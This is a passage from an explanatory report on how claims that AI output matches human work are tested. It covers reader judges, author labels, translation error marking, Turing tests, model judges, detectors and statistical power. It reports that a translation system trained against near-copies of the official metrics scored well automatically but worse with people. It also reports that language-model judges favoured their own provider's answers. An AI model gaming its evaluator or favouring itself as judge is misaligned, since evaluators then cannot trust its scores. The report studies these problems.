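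The result for the fine-tuned model is based on 4,320 judgements but only 30 AI passages, one for each author. It does hold across authors, since readers preferred the AI's writing for 28 of the 30. The comparison with human writers is a more serious limitation. The writers were imitating someone else for $75, using 20 excerpts and whatever else they knew of the author, while the model had trained on everything the author had published. The experiment shows that a specially trained model can beat talented young writers at short imitations, but it did not compare the model with those writers' own fiction or with Atwood's.

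In March 2026, *The New York Times* published a quiz that asked general readers to compare human and AI passages. According to Chakrabarty and colleagues, more than 86,000 people took part, and 54% preferred the AI's passages. As in Deezer's three-track survey, the large number of participants makes the percentage precise only for the items they saw.

A 54% split in judges' choices may mean little. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) showed 251 judges pairs of opinion pieces and asked which one a human had written. The writers of both had used a chatbot and had mostly pasted in its text, but one group of writers had received a warning about AI detection. Judges chose that group's pieces 54% of the time, although Tabach found no measurable difference between the two groups' texts. The experiment used only 41 pieces, so a few that happened to sound natural could have produced the whole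 effect.

### Whose verdict should count

One response to such disagreements is to trust only the experts, because they agree with each other more, notice faults that others miss, and know what good work in the field looks like. Davis takes this view of poetry when he writes that it is close to an objective truth that a real Whitman poem is better than its imitation. The opposite view is that most writing is for ordinary readers, so if they enjoy an AI story more, a critic's objection is no reason for them to stop.

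The second view is more convincing for enjoyment, but it requires judges who belong to the audience. People who read poetry a few times a year are not the audience for T. S. Eliot, so Porter and Machery's ratings are weak evidence of what poetry readers want. Chakrabarty and colleagues regard their general readers as broadly representative of book buyers, but people who buy Han Kang or Lydia Davis may have tastes closer to the trained writers' than to the average graduate's. A publisher of literary fiction would learn most from its own customers' ratings.

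A parity claim needs judges who are experts in the subject when ordinary readers can't see the faults, such as errors in medical advice, though experts won't necessarily prefer the human's work. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, 43 licensed mental health clinicians rated answers to letters from a newspaper advice column without knowing who wrote each answer. They rated the AI's answers significantly higher for emotional empathy than the human expert's (3.45 to 3.05 out of 5). The AI's answers also averaged higher for scientific quality, but that difference was not significant, and the study was too small to detect modest differences.

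A single group of readers who can reliably tell AI text from human text is enough to refute a claim that nobody can. Such a claim should therefore be tested on the most practised readers available, whether or not they can write well themselves. Testing it on people who have rarely seen AI text mainly measures their inexperience. A narrower claim, such as that most newspaper readers won't notice AI text, should be tested on ordinary newspaper readers.

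*Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025), a study of very short Spanish fiction, also found that experts and enthusiasts judged differently, and it recommends using both kinds of reader. That is sensible as long as their results are reported separately. If Chakrabarty and colleagues had averaged their two groups' quality verdicts on prompted text with equal weight, they would have reported that readers choose the AI passage 42% of the time, which is true of neither the trained writers nor the general readers.

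## What judges are asked, shown and told

The trained writers and general readers disagreed about prompted AI prose even though they answered the same questions about the same passages. A single group of judges may also reach different verdicts on the same outputs, depending on how the tester words the question, how much time the judges have, whether they can ask their own questions, and what they know about who made the work.

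### Four questions about two texts

Suppose a museum has two English versions of a Spanish wall text, one by its usual translator and one by a program. The translator's version is lively but gives the wrong year for a painting and leaves out an adjective. The program's version is accurate but rather flat. The museum can ask its judges four questions.

| Question | Likely answer | What the answer can miss |
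|---|---|---|
| Which one did a person write? | The translator's, because it is livelier | Whether either text is any good |
| Which one is better? | The translator's | The wrong year, if the judges don't read Spanish |
| How good is this one, from 0 to 100? | About 80 for each | Differences that only show side by side |
| What errors does it contain? | One serious and one small error by the translator, none by the program | The liveliness |

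Comparing the same two texts has now produced two human wins, a tie and a machine win. Each answer supports a different claim, and none is wrong.

Judges asked which text a person wrote can detect differences that don't affect which text they prefer. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), from Google DeepMind, participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices, some written by people and some by language models. They identified the source more often than chance, though less than 75% of the time. But when they said how far they agreed with each justification, they showed no overall preference for either source.

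Asking judges which of two outputs is better doesn't show how good either one is. A judge can prefer one of two terrible translations even though neither should be printed. Scores measure the quality of each output, but small differences can disappear when judges rate one item at a time, as happened with the speech system VITS.

### Professional translators mark the errors

Judges who mark errors have to point to what is wrong. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) tested how much this matters by varying the judges and the question separately. They chose ten translations of each news text from the 2020 Conference on Machine Translation, including two human translations for Chinese to English and three for English to German. Crowd workers and professional translators scored the translations on a scale from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). A separate group of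 professionals marked every error under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). All the judges could see the whole document.

Each marked error adds penalty points, so the best possible score is 0. A major error, such as a mistranslation that changes the meaning, adds 5 points, a minor error adds 1, and a minor punctuation error adds 0.1. A segment too garbled for anyone to mark individual errors gets 25. The museum's translator would probably score 6, with 5 points for the wrong year and 1 for the missing adjective, and the program would probably score 0.

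The table gives the rank of each human translation under the different methods, with the conference's own results in the first row.

| Judges and question | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Official judges, 0 to 100 | 9th of 9 (the other was not scored) | 1st, 4th and 10th of 10 |
| Crowd workers, 0 to 6 | 2nd and 7th of 10 | 1st, 2nd and 5th of 10 |
| Professionals, 0 to 6 | 1st and 2nd of 10 | 1st, 2nd and 3rd of 10 |
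| Professionals, marking errors | 1st and 2nd of 10 | 1st, 2nd and 3rd of 10 |

A human translation that had ranked last came second when professionals marked errors. But the professionals who used the plain scale had already put every human translation above every machine translation. The second and third rows share a scale, so the reversal comes mainly from the change of judges, although the professionals also gave three ratings per segment and the crowd workers only one. The official judges for Chinese to English also compared each translation with a human reference instead of the Chinese source, so they may have marked down good translations, including the one ranked last, for using different words from the reference.

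Freitag and colleagues write that error marking makes the human lead even more visible. The lead is larger in raw points, but the two scales have different units. One way to compare them is to divide the human lead by the score difference between the best and worst machine. For Chinese to English, the weaker human translation led the best machine by 1.9 times that difference on the 0-to-6 scale and by 1.7 times when professionals marked errors, so by this measure error marking did not widen the lead.

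Machines translating into German lost more than four times as many points for mistranslation as people did, but people lost more for adding things that were not in the source, perhaps because they wanted the sentence to read well. For Chinese to English, one human translation had the worst score of all ten for minor errors and the second best for major ones. The result therefore depends a little on how heavily major errors are weighted, but both human translations would still have come out ahead if major and minor errors had counted equally.

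Translators who mark errors also differ in strictness. For Chinese to English, the most lenient of the six deducted an average of 3.5 points per segment and the strictest 6.3. That difference is about twice the human lead over the best machine, so if one annotator marked the human translation and another marked the machine's, either translation could score better. Freitag and colleagues avoided this by having each annotator mark all ten translations of a document.

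For one of the three German translations, linguists had reworded an existing human translation as freely as they could. The official judges ranked it last, but the professionals ranked it above all seven machine systems. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check. That may be true, but the official judges for German were a mix of researchers and translators, so the preference is apparently not limited to crowd workers.

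### Fiction and the limits of error marking

By 2025 the conference's own judges were also marking errors, and Kocmi and colleagues found that literary texts were the easiest to translate. This is surprising because publishers and translators usually consider fiction hard to translate.

The small sample of amateur fiction may explain part of it, but so may the method. Under MQM a translation can only lose points, so a sentence that perfectly recreates a joke scores 0, the same as one that is correct but forgettable. MQM has a category for awkward style, but annotators of the German translations in 2020 rated more than 95% of such errors as less than major, so a clumsy sentence usually lost one point at most. They rated more than a quarter of mistranslations as major, at five points each. This weighting is reasonable for a news report, but readers of a novel may forgive a wrong word sooner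 than the loss of the narrator's voice.

In 2025 judges also gave a score from 0 to 100. They could in principle have used it to reward good prose, but they gave it just after searching the text for faults. The organisers had also picked kinds of text that people could judge without special knowledge of the field, so nobody had to be a practised reader of fiction. A high score on the literary texts is good evidence that the translations contained few visible errors, but nobody asked the judges whether people would enjoy reading them.

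The title of *AI translation of literary texts is "fine", but readers still prefer human translations* (2026) describes a result that error marking could easily miss, since readers may prefer another translation to one that has no serious errors.

A tester can ask judges both to mark errors and to state a preference. In *Large language models effectively leverage document-level context for literary translation*, Karpinska and Iyyer (2023) hired translators to do both for translated paragraphs from novels and other literary works. The work covered 18 language pairs and took about 350 hours. GPT-3.5 translated better when it received a whole paragraph than when it received one sentence at a time, but critical errors remained in the better version, which a preference alone would not have revealed. The study compared machine translations only with each other, so it is not evidence about parity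 with human translators.

### The Turing test

The imitation game, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, lets the judge ask questions, whereas the judges described so far saw only finished work. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is the woman, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's place, and the test is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes of questioning.

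Turing's prediction is a weak standard for parity. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) reports that interrogators in *Human or Not*, a large online version of the game, were right 60% of the time. This is within Turing's limit, but over many games it clearly shows that interrogators can distinguish people from machines better than chance. The Loebner Prize, an annual competition for chatbots, ran from 1990 to 2020 without any program passing.

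Many later tests dropped the third participant, so that a judge talks to one partner and says whether it is a person. This makes the pass mark hard to interpret, because judges may lean towards answering "human" whoever they talk to. If they call a program human in 60% of chats but real people human in 75%, the program has passed the halfway mark but is still judged human less often than people are. Jones and Bergen kept Turing's arrangement of two witnesses at once, in which choosing the program means rejecting the person. An even split then means that judges could not tell the two apart.

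GPT-4.5's persona raised its share of wins from 36% to 73%. This greatly strengthens the claim that the program can pass for a person, but the version without a persona comes closer to supporting the claim that judges can't tell the two apart, because 36% is nearer to an even split. An interrogator who knew that judges usually picked the persona version as the human could have reversed every answer and identified GPT-4.5 correctly in 73% of games.

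This makes such a result less durable than a real tie. Judges who pick the program because it seems more human than the human are relying on a false idea of how people write, which they could correct if told the answers, whereas judges who perceive no difference would learn nothing from them. A bank worried about fraud should still take the 73% seriously, since its customers get no such feedback.

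Two 2024 papers on GPT-4 have titles that blur the distinction, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* and *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*. The second paper also changed the setting by having judges read transcripts of conversations that someone else had conducted. Judges who read a transcript can't ask a follow-up question when an answer makes them suspicious, so the test measures how the program's replies look to a bystander.

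### Longer conversations and other languages

Five minutes of typing allows only a few exchanges. Suppose a program gives itself away once every 20 minutes on average, at random moments. The chance of at least one giveaway in a conversation of t minutes is

1 − e^(−t/20)

The same program could have a 22% chance of failing a five-minute test and a 95% chance of failing an hour-long one. A five-minute result therefore supports claims about brief contact, such as a first message from a stranger, much better than claims about prolonged contact, such as with a colleague or friend.

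More time helps only if judges use it well. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a test in Finnish. The researchers had expected the language and the cultural knowledge involved to make the test harder for a language model. Judges recorded their opinion roughly five times per game, so the results show how opinions developed.

| Opinions | Correct | Undecided | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
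| Over the course of the games (178) | 37% | 24% | 39% |
| Final verdicts (36) | 47% | 8% | 44% |

By the end, the judges were much more willing to commit to an opinion but hardly more accurate. Among those who had made up their minds, 49% of interim opinions and 52% of final opinions were right. Some ways of questioning even misled the judges.

The researchers had announced in advance what would count as passing, and the model met the criterion. They subtracted the share of incorrect verdicts from the share of correct ones, so a score of 0 would mean that judges had no ability to tell. The score was 0.03, but with only 36 games, this is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.30 to 0.36. At the upper end, judges would be right 64% of the time and wrong 28%, so they would clearly have some ability to tell. The test therefore gives good reason to doubt that Finnish protects its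 speakers from imitation, but rather little evidence that they can't detect it at all.

### Judges who don't know that AI is involved

Every interrogator in a Turing test knows that one of the witnesses is a machine. People who receive an email or read a web page usually get no such warning, and the warning makes a large difference. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, participants compared pairs of passages on moral questions, one by a person and one by a computer, without knowing that a computer was involved. After the participants had rated the passages' quality, the researchers asked what group of people they thought had written them. Only seven participants, or 2.5%, guessed that some of the text came from AI. More than half thought that undergraduates had written everything.

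That figure can't be compared directly with an accuracy rate, because the question suggested a human author. It does show that a test asking "person or machine?" measures what people can notice when they are looking, and that most people may not look in ordinary life.

Asking for quality ratings before mentioning AI also prevents guesses about authorship from affecting the ratings. Readers who know that half the texts are machine-made will start guessing which ones, even if the authors' names are hidden, and may then mark down whatever seems artificial.

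### "Bot or not"

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University studied ratings and guesses in *Bot or not*, published in *Judgment and Decision Making* in 2026. They used six short stories, three by humans and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, 1,682 adults took part in the first experiment (an earlier preprint reported 1,498). Each read one story and rated its quality and how engaging and absorbing it was.

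The researchers told some readers that a person had written their story and others that AI had, and some were told the wrong author. The true author and the stated author varied independently, so the experiment can separate the effect of the text from the effect of the label.

Readers rated ChatGPT's stories higher than the human ones for both quality and engagement. They also rated a story higher when they believed that a person had written it, whoever the real author was. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reported that ChatGPT's stories received the highest ratings when they were labelled as human-written. The label mattered less to readers with a positive view of AI, who gave higher ratings to stories labelled as AI-written.

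In two further experiments, 905 other people each read a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and tried to pick the human one. About 40% succeeded in one experiment and 52% in the other. The preprint describes this as no better than chance, and The Star's headline says that people cannot tell. That is fair for the second experiment. But if about half of the 905 took part in each, guessing would produce a result as low as 40% less than once in ten thousand attempts. Those readers had noticed a difference and drawn the wrong conclusion, like the interrogators who took GPT-4.5 for the human. Better guesses were associated with experience with AI but not with familiarity with fiction, which fits what Russell and colleagues found with articles.

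Each of the six stories had roughly 280 readers in the first experiment, but three human stories and three AI stories are too few to represent human and AI fiction. The evidence for the label effect is stronger, because the researchers attached both labels to the same stories.

### The effect of naming the author

Other experiments have found the same penalty. *Can AI tell good stories?* (Chu and Liu, 2024) compared ChatGPT's stories with human ones from earlier persuasion research and found that readers often became as immersed in ChatGPT's. But people who believed a story came from AI rated it poorly even when a person had written it, according to the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024).

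Researchers have also tried to remove the penalty for an AI label. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing* describes experiments in which thousands of people read poems and stories by ChatGPT, labelled as written by either a human or an AI. The researchers varied the point of view, emotional tone and form, and tried aliens, animals and robots as characters, but none of these changes consistently reduced the penalty. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, apparently about the same research, calls the bias persistent and difficult to reduce.

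Labels can sway judges even when the question is narrower. Princeton CDH's *Everyone prefers human writers even AI* (2025) reports that Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin asked 556 people which of two texts better captured a particular style, without mentioning enjoyment or worth. They sometimes swapped the labels, and the same text received significantly different ratings depending on its label.

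A label can create or remove a tie between human and AI outputs. *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences* measured how much empathy people felt for stories by other people and by ChatGPT. In some comparisons ChatGPT's story came from an existing collection, and in others ChatGPT wrote it in response to a story the participant had told.

| ChatGPT's story | Author not named (human / AI) | Author named (human / AI) |
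|---|---|---|
| From an existing collection | 4.01 / 3.83 | 4.10 / 3.61 |
| Written for the participant | 3.96 / 4.30 | 3.93 / 4.02 |

Naming the author shifted the comparison against ChatGPT by about 0.3 points in both rows. In the first row, this widened a small human lead. In the second, it turned a clear lead for ChatGPT into a difference that was no longer statistically significant. Someone who saw only the bottom right-hand figures could announce that human and AI stories arouse equal empathy, when in fact the readers had responded more strongly to ChatGPT's stories until they learned where they came from. (ChatGPT also had an advantage in that row, because the human stories were not written for the participant.)

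Whether to tell judges that an AI wrote the text depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is about the text itself, the tester should hide the author. If a publisher wants to know how readers will receive a book with "written by AI" on the cover, the tester needs to show the label because it is part of the product. A lower rating in a labelled test doesn't establish that the writing is worse, since the label could have lowered it.

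Ratings may exaggerate how much an AI label would change what readers do. In an article that Bahamas B2B republished as *Who Wrote It Better?*, researchers describe having ChatGPT write a short story in the style of the American author Jason Brown and recruiting a nationally representative sample of readers. People said they preferred human writing, but most spent as much time and money on a story with an AI label as on one without. A publisher that printed the label might lose some goodwill but still sell about as many copies, though an experiment with one story is weak evidence for deciding whether to print it.

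## When the judge is a machine

Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers often use programs instead, either to score the quality of an output or to detect whether a person or a machine produced it. The best programs are now very good at detection, but their quality scores can be badly wrong, especially when developers have used similar programs to build the system under test.

### A winner that people ranked lower

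The 2025 Conference on Machine Translation had 60 systems to compare, too many for its human judges, so the organisers first ranked them automatically. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) describes the ranking, which combined five metrics, or programs that score translations. Two metrics used GEMBA, a method that prompts a general language model to grade a translation against the source text. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A. The other three metrics were neural networks trained to predict the score a person would give.

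Shy-hunyuan-MT, a fairly small system, came first in this automatic ranking for 15 of the 16 language pairs that people also judged. Human judges gave it the best average score of any machine in only one pair, English to Korean, and its lead there was not significant. The table shows five of the pairs in which it came first in the automatic ranking.

| Language pair | Rank among 18 systems, by human score | Its human score | Best system's human score |
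|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 2nd | 88.2 | 88.4 |
| English to Russian | 2nd | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| English to Icelandic | 4th | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| English to Japanese | 7th | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 12th (tied) | 3.2 | 77.0 |

Kocmi and colleagues suspect that the system's training explains much of the difference. Its developers used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces translations, a metric scores them, and training makes high-scoring translations more likely. They scored translations with close variants of two metrics from the official ranking: GEMBA with a different language model, and a larger version of XCOMET, one of the ranking's three neural networks.

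Other teams used re-ranking, in which a system produces many translations of a text and the team submits the one that a metric scored highest. A metric's score combines a translation's real quality with the metric's own error, and both methods exploit this. Suppose a system translates a text ten times, and the translations' real quality and the metric's errors vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the highest-scoring translation will score about 11 points above the system's usual level but be only about 5 points better. The other half of the gain comes from selecting for errors that raise the score.

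Averaging several metrics reduces this problem only if they make different errors, and the organisers warn that trained metrics' scores are often highly correlated. But half of the gain in the example is real, and Shy-hunyuan-MT was a good system for its size. Human evaluators ranked it first in 10 language pairs among openly released systems with at most 20 billion parameters.

The Egyptian Arabic result probably has a different cause. Kocmi and colleagues report that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of news and books, instead of the Egyptian variety. Metrics that don't take the target variety as an input can't penalise this. All three neural networks scored Shy-hunyuan-MT above GPT-4.1. The two GEMBA judges, whose instructions named the target language, scored GPT-4.1 higher, but only by 78.4 to 76.3 and by 84.1 to 75.0. People preferred GPT-4.1 by 77.0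 to 3.2.

The organisers also used automatic ranking to choose about 18 systems per language pair for human judging, so a system ranked too low could miss the human evaluation. For 2026, WMT planned to have people judge every system, except perhaps obviously bad ones.

Metrics that compare a translation with a human reference have another problem as tests of parity, because a machine can match the reference's score only by copying the reference.

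### Synthetic speech that scored better than recordings

In speech synthesis, one parity claim relied partly on an automatic measure. In *VALL-E 2*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) presented a Microsoft system that imitates a voice from a short sample. They claimed it was the first such system to reach human parity, which they defined as doing better than real recordings on accuracy, naturalness and similarity to the speaker. A program measured accuracy, and 20 native speakers of American English rated naturalness and similarity, using 40 test cases.

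To measure accuracy, Chen and colleagues had a speech recognition program transcribe the audio and counted its word errors. They also report two automatic measures that were not part of the definition. One program predicts how listeners would rate the sound quality, and another estimates whether two recordings come from the same speaker.

| Measure | Real recordings | VALL-E (older system) | VALL-E 2 | VALL-E 2, faster variant |
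|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate (program) | 1.6% | 3.1% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Sound quality, 1 to 5 (program) | 3.891 | 3.985 | 3.987 | 4.000 |
| Similarity to the speaker, −1 to 1 (program) | 0.779 | 0.633 | 0.643 | 0.635 |
| Similarity to the speaker, 1 to 5 (listeners) | 4.13 | 4.45 | 4.61 | 4.51 |
| Naturalness compared with recordings, −3 to 3 (listeners) | 0 | −0.268 | 0.033 | −0.167 |

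The programs' scores sometimes conflict with the listeners' ratings. The sound-quality program scored even the older system above real recordings, which listeners found more natural. It scored the faster variant of VALL-E 2 highest of all, but listeners rated that variant below the recordings, so it would not have met the definition of parity. Listeners also thought the imitation was closer to the voice sample than another recording of the same person was, while the similarity program scored the other recording as closer. If Chen and colleagues had used the program's similarity scores, they could not have claimed parity.

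The word error rate measures how well a program can transcribe the speech. Much of the 1.6% for real recordings is probably the program's own mistakes, so a lower rate doesn't mean the synthetic voice reads better than a person. When Chen and colleagues generated each sentence five times and kept the version with the best automatic scores, the error rate fell to 0.7%, less than half the rate for real recordings.

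The claim therefore depends heavily on a tiny lead of 0.033 in the listeners' naturalness score, for which the paper gives no margin of error. The test also had fewer judges and test cases than Tan and colleagues' rules require. Microsoft had no plans to release VALL-E 2 to the public, so outside researchers could not easily repeat the listening test with new sentences.

### Models that favour their own provider

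A language model that judges quality may favour its own outputs or those of other models from the same company. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) measured this using 50 medical conversations, each with the second half of the user's last message deleted. Four models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, responded to every conversation. The same models then judged whether each of the 200 answers dealt appropriately with the missing information, for example by asking a question instead of giving a confident diagnosis.

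Some judges rate all models leniently, which can look like favouritism when they rate their own answers. After adjusting for this, Afrasyab still found that judges favoured their own provider's model. For GPT-5.5, the effect raised the probability of a favourable verdict by about 10 percentage points. Excluding each model's own judge changed which model appeared safest.

The p-value was 0.04, the smallest this test could produce. There are only 24 ways to pair four judges with four models, and 1/24 is about 0.04. The true pairing showed more favouritism than any of the other 23. But the experiment covers only four judges, and Afrasyab added this analysis after the original plan.

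The model judges were also lenient. In a sample of 50 answers, they approved 66% to 84%, while two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%. The four models agreed with each other more (a kappa of 0.65) than any of them agreed with the majority view of three physicians (0.20 to 0.43), one of whom was Afrasyab. Model judges may share faults, so agreement among them is weak evidence that they are right.

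None of the medical answers came from people, so the experiment can't show whether model judges favour machines over humans. Results from the 2026 translation conference hint that they might. Across all language pairs, the model judge built by Kim and colleagues gave an average rank of 1.3 to translations that people made by editing machine output and 13.3 to those that people wrote from scratch, although the conference's human judges saw little difference between them. The model may prefer machine wording, but the two kinds of translation mostly covered different languages, which could also explain the gap.

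### Correcting the machine with a small human sample

Researchers often check a model judge against people on a small sample and, if the two agree well, analyse the model's scores as though people had given them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows with simulations that this practice produces too many false findings. For many measures of agreement, the risk is greatest when agreement is almost perfect, partly because a judge with little random error makes even a slight bias look statistically significant.

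A better use of the small sample is to estimate the model's bias and remove it. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Suppose the newspaper editor from the earlier example wants to compare the program's summaries with the reporters' for 1,000 meetings. A model judge scores both summaries of every meeting, and readers score both for 100 meetings chosen at random. The corrected estimate of the program's lead is

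D = H + λ(A − B)

H is the program's average lead according to readers on their 100 meetings. B is its average lead according to the model on the same 100, and A is its average lead according to the model on the other 900. The weight λ, calculated from the data, is close to zero when the model's scores are poor predictors of the readers' scores.

Suppose the readers put the program 2 points behind (H = −2), while the model puts it 5 points ahead on the same meetings (B = 5) and 6 points ahead on the rest (A = 6). With λ = 1, the corrected lead is −2 + (6 − 5) = −1. Any constant bias towards the program in the model's scores raises A and B equally and cancels out. The remaining 1-point difference between A and B suggests that the readers' 100 meetings were slightly less favourable to the program than the others.

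The gain in precision depends on how strongly the model's scores correlate with the readers' scores. For the table, we assume that the program's lead has a standard deviation across meetings of 20 points in the readers' scores and 13 in the model's, and that the two leads have a correlation of 0.7.

| Scores used | Program's estimated lead | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model only, 1,000 meetings | 5.9 | 5.1 to 6.7 |
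| Readers only, 100 meetings | −2.0 | −5.9 to 1.9 |
| Both, with the correction | −1.0 | −3.9 to 1.9 |

The model's scores alone give a precise estimate that is almost certainly wrong. The corrected interval is about a quarter narrower than the interval from the readers' scores alone. To get the same precision without the model, the editor would need readers to score about 180 meetings.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested the method on six sets of translations that people had already scored in full. They repeatedly hid most of the human scores and tried to recover the true difference between two systems. The 95% confidence intervals based only on GEMBA's scores contained the true difference about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time, as they should, and were narrower than those based on the human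 scores alone.

The share of human work saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the model's and people's score differences. Arawjo suggests the squared correlation should be at least 0.4 to make the method worthwhile, and sets a minimum of 15 human-scored items. The correction can only align the model's scores with those of the people in the sample. If those people can't spot factual errors without a transcript, the corrected scores won't reflect those errors either.

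### Programs that identify AI text

Programs that judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text can be checked against a known answer. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested four AI-text detectors on 1,992 passages of six kinds, including news, novels, restaurant reviews and résumés. They matched human passages with versions by four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A detector can err by flagging a human text as AI or by letting an AI text pass as human. Each detector gives a passage a score, and the user decides how high the score must be for the passage to count as AI. A higher threshold wrongly flags fewer human texts but misses more AI texts.

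The best detector, from the company Pangram, had essentially no false positives or false negatives on medium and long passages, and slightly more on short ones. It was the only one of the four that could keep its false positive rate at or below 0.5% and still identify AI text reliably. The one free, open-source detector did so poorly that Jabarian and Imas consider it unsuitable for high-stakes use. A claim that "detectors" can or can't recognize AI text therefore means little unless it names the detector.

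General language models can now also tell AI text from human text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, including essays, fiction, news and peer reviews. Models had to judge who had written each text from that text alone, without web access or examples for comparison. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and a newer version of Pangram's detector each recognized 97% of the entirely AI-generated texts. Out of 9,687 human texts in English, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none.

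One author works for Pangram and another for Google DeepMind, but the data are public, so others can check the results. Because the models might have seen some of the texts in training, Desai and colleagues also tested them on 200 stories published or generated after the models' training data ended. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction.

The programs had more trouble when a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or polished the prose. In a smaller sample, the best of them, Claude Fable 5.2, recognized the AI's part in 81% of such texts. Some of the misses result from the datasets' definition of AI prose, which includes texts where a model changed only a few words.

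This ability is recent. On the same sample, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, labelled the prose correctly 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.2, from 2025, reached 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94%. Someone who used GPT-4o as the judge in 2024 could have concluded that programs can hardly tell AI text from human text, only for newer models to overturn that within two years.

A program may easily distinguish AI text from human text even when most readers can't. Even a very simple program can do better than people, as Davis's rule did with the poems from Porter and Machery's experiment. A claim that AI text is "indistinguishable" should therefore specify the judge, whether that is a casual reader, a practised reader of AI text or a particular program. The claim can be true for casual readers even if a program identifies every item.

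### Detectable differences and quality

If a program can identify AI text, the text must differ from human writing in some way, but it isn't necessarily worse. Desai and colleagues also asked models to name the company behind each AI text and explain their answers. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Some of the clues the models cited have nothing to do with quality, such as GPT models' use of curly quotation marks and omission of the comma before "and" in a list, or the spaces Claude puts around its dashes.

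Other clues do matter to readers. Gemini's news articles contain invented quotations and named sources, a serious fault in journalism. GPT's articles point out gaps in the evidence instead of filling them with made-up details, which many editors would consider a strength. These explanations may not reveal what led a model to its answer, but they suggest what a tester should check separately, such as whether the people quoted in an article exist.

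Programs can recognize individual human writers too. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 confidential peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Its success depended largely on how much of a reviewer's writing it had probably seen in training. Recognizing a reviewer is not evidence that the review was worse than others.

Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment is a more direct test. The prompted passages that a detector most confidently identified as AI put off trained writers but not general readers. The features the detector picked up, or others that came with them, made the text worse only for the trained writers.

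## Why "no significant difference" does not show parity

Many parity claims follow Microsoft's 2018 rule and count the absence of a significant difference between human and AI scores as parity. A significance test assumes that the two are equal until the data strongly contradict it. Small or careless studies seldom produce such data, so they are the most likely to result in a claim of parity.

Läubli and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that the word "parity" may lead readers to expect evidence of equivalence, which Microsoft's definition doesn't require. Many evaluations don't even include a significance test. Arawjo cites a review of more than 400 papers on AI benchmarks, which found that only 16% reported any statistics.

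### How often a small test misses a real difference

Graham and colleagues calculated the power of the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which the Conference on Machine Translation uses to compare systems. They measured effect size as the probability that a translation by the weaker system scores higher than one by the stronger system. This probability is 0.50 when the systems are equally good and falls as the gap widens. Researchers conventionally aim for a power of at least 0.8, which means the test misses a real difference at most one time in five.

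| Translations per system | Effect size 0.40 | Effect size 0.44 | Effect size 0.47 | Effect size 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 0.438 | 0.188 | 0.081 | 0.056 |
| 110 | 0.730 | 0.336 | 0.120 | 0.057 |
| 385 | 0.998 | 0.824 | 0.302 | 0.077 |
| 1,485 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.809 | 0.156 |

The 0.44 column is the most relevant to the Microsoft claim. In Microsoft's scores for sentences originally written in Chinese, two versions of the system outscored the human reference 43% and 45% of the time. A test with 55 items has a power of only 0.188 for an effect of about that size, so it would miss the difference about four times in five. With 385 items, the power rises to 0.824. Microsoft's headline sample contained only 92 such sentences, which gives a test on them a power of about 0.25 for Combo-6, or about one chance in four of detecting the human lead if it was real.

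The table also supports Graham and colleagues' explanation for their whole-article tie. With about 110 articles per translation, a test misses a difference of this size two times in three.

As a system gets closer to human quality, a test needs more items to detect the remaining difference. A system with an effect size of 0.47 requires nearly 1,500 translations, and at 0.49 even that many give a power of only 0.156. Testing fewer items therefore saves money and makes a finding of "no significant difference" more likely, which benefits a team hoping for a tie.

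The rank-sum test treats the human and machine scores as unrelated, although both usually come from the same sentences. A difficult sentence tends to lower both scores, and subtracting one from the other removes that shared effect. Arawjo therefore recommends analysing the difference within each item, which can reveal a gap with fewer items than the table suggests.

A tie from a large test is better evidence of parity, but its strength depends on the size of the difference being ruled out. The test that found a tie between Combo-6 and the corrected Google translation used nearly 900 translations from each. Its power was about 0.83 for an effect size of 0.46 but only about 0.59 for 0.47, on a scale where 0.5 means no difference. The tie therefore makes a moderate difference unlikely, but a small one is still quite possible.

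Very large tests have the opposite fault. If 100,000 comparisons split 50.5% to 49.5%, the p-value is below 0.002, so parity would be rejected even though no reader is likely to care about the difference. The problem with both small and large tests is that nobody has specified how large a difference matters.

### The equivalence test

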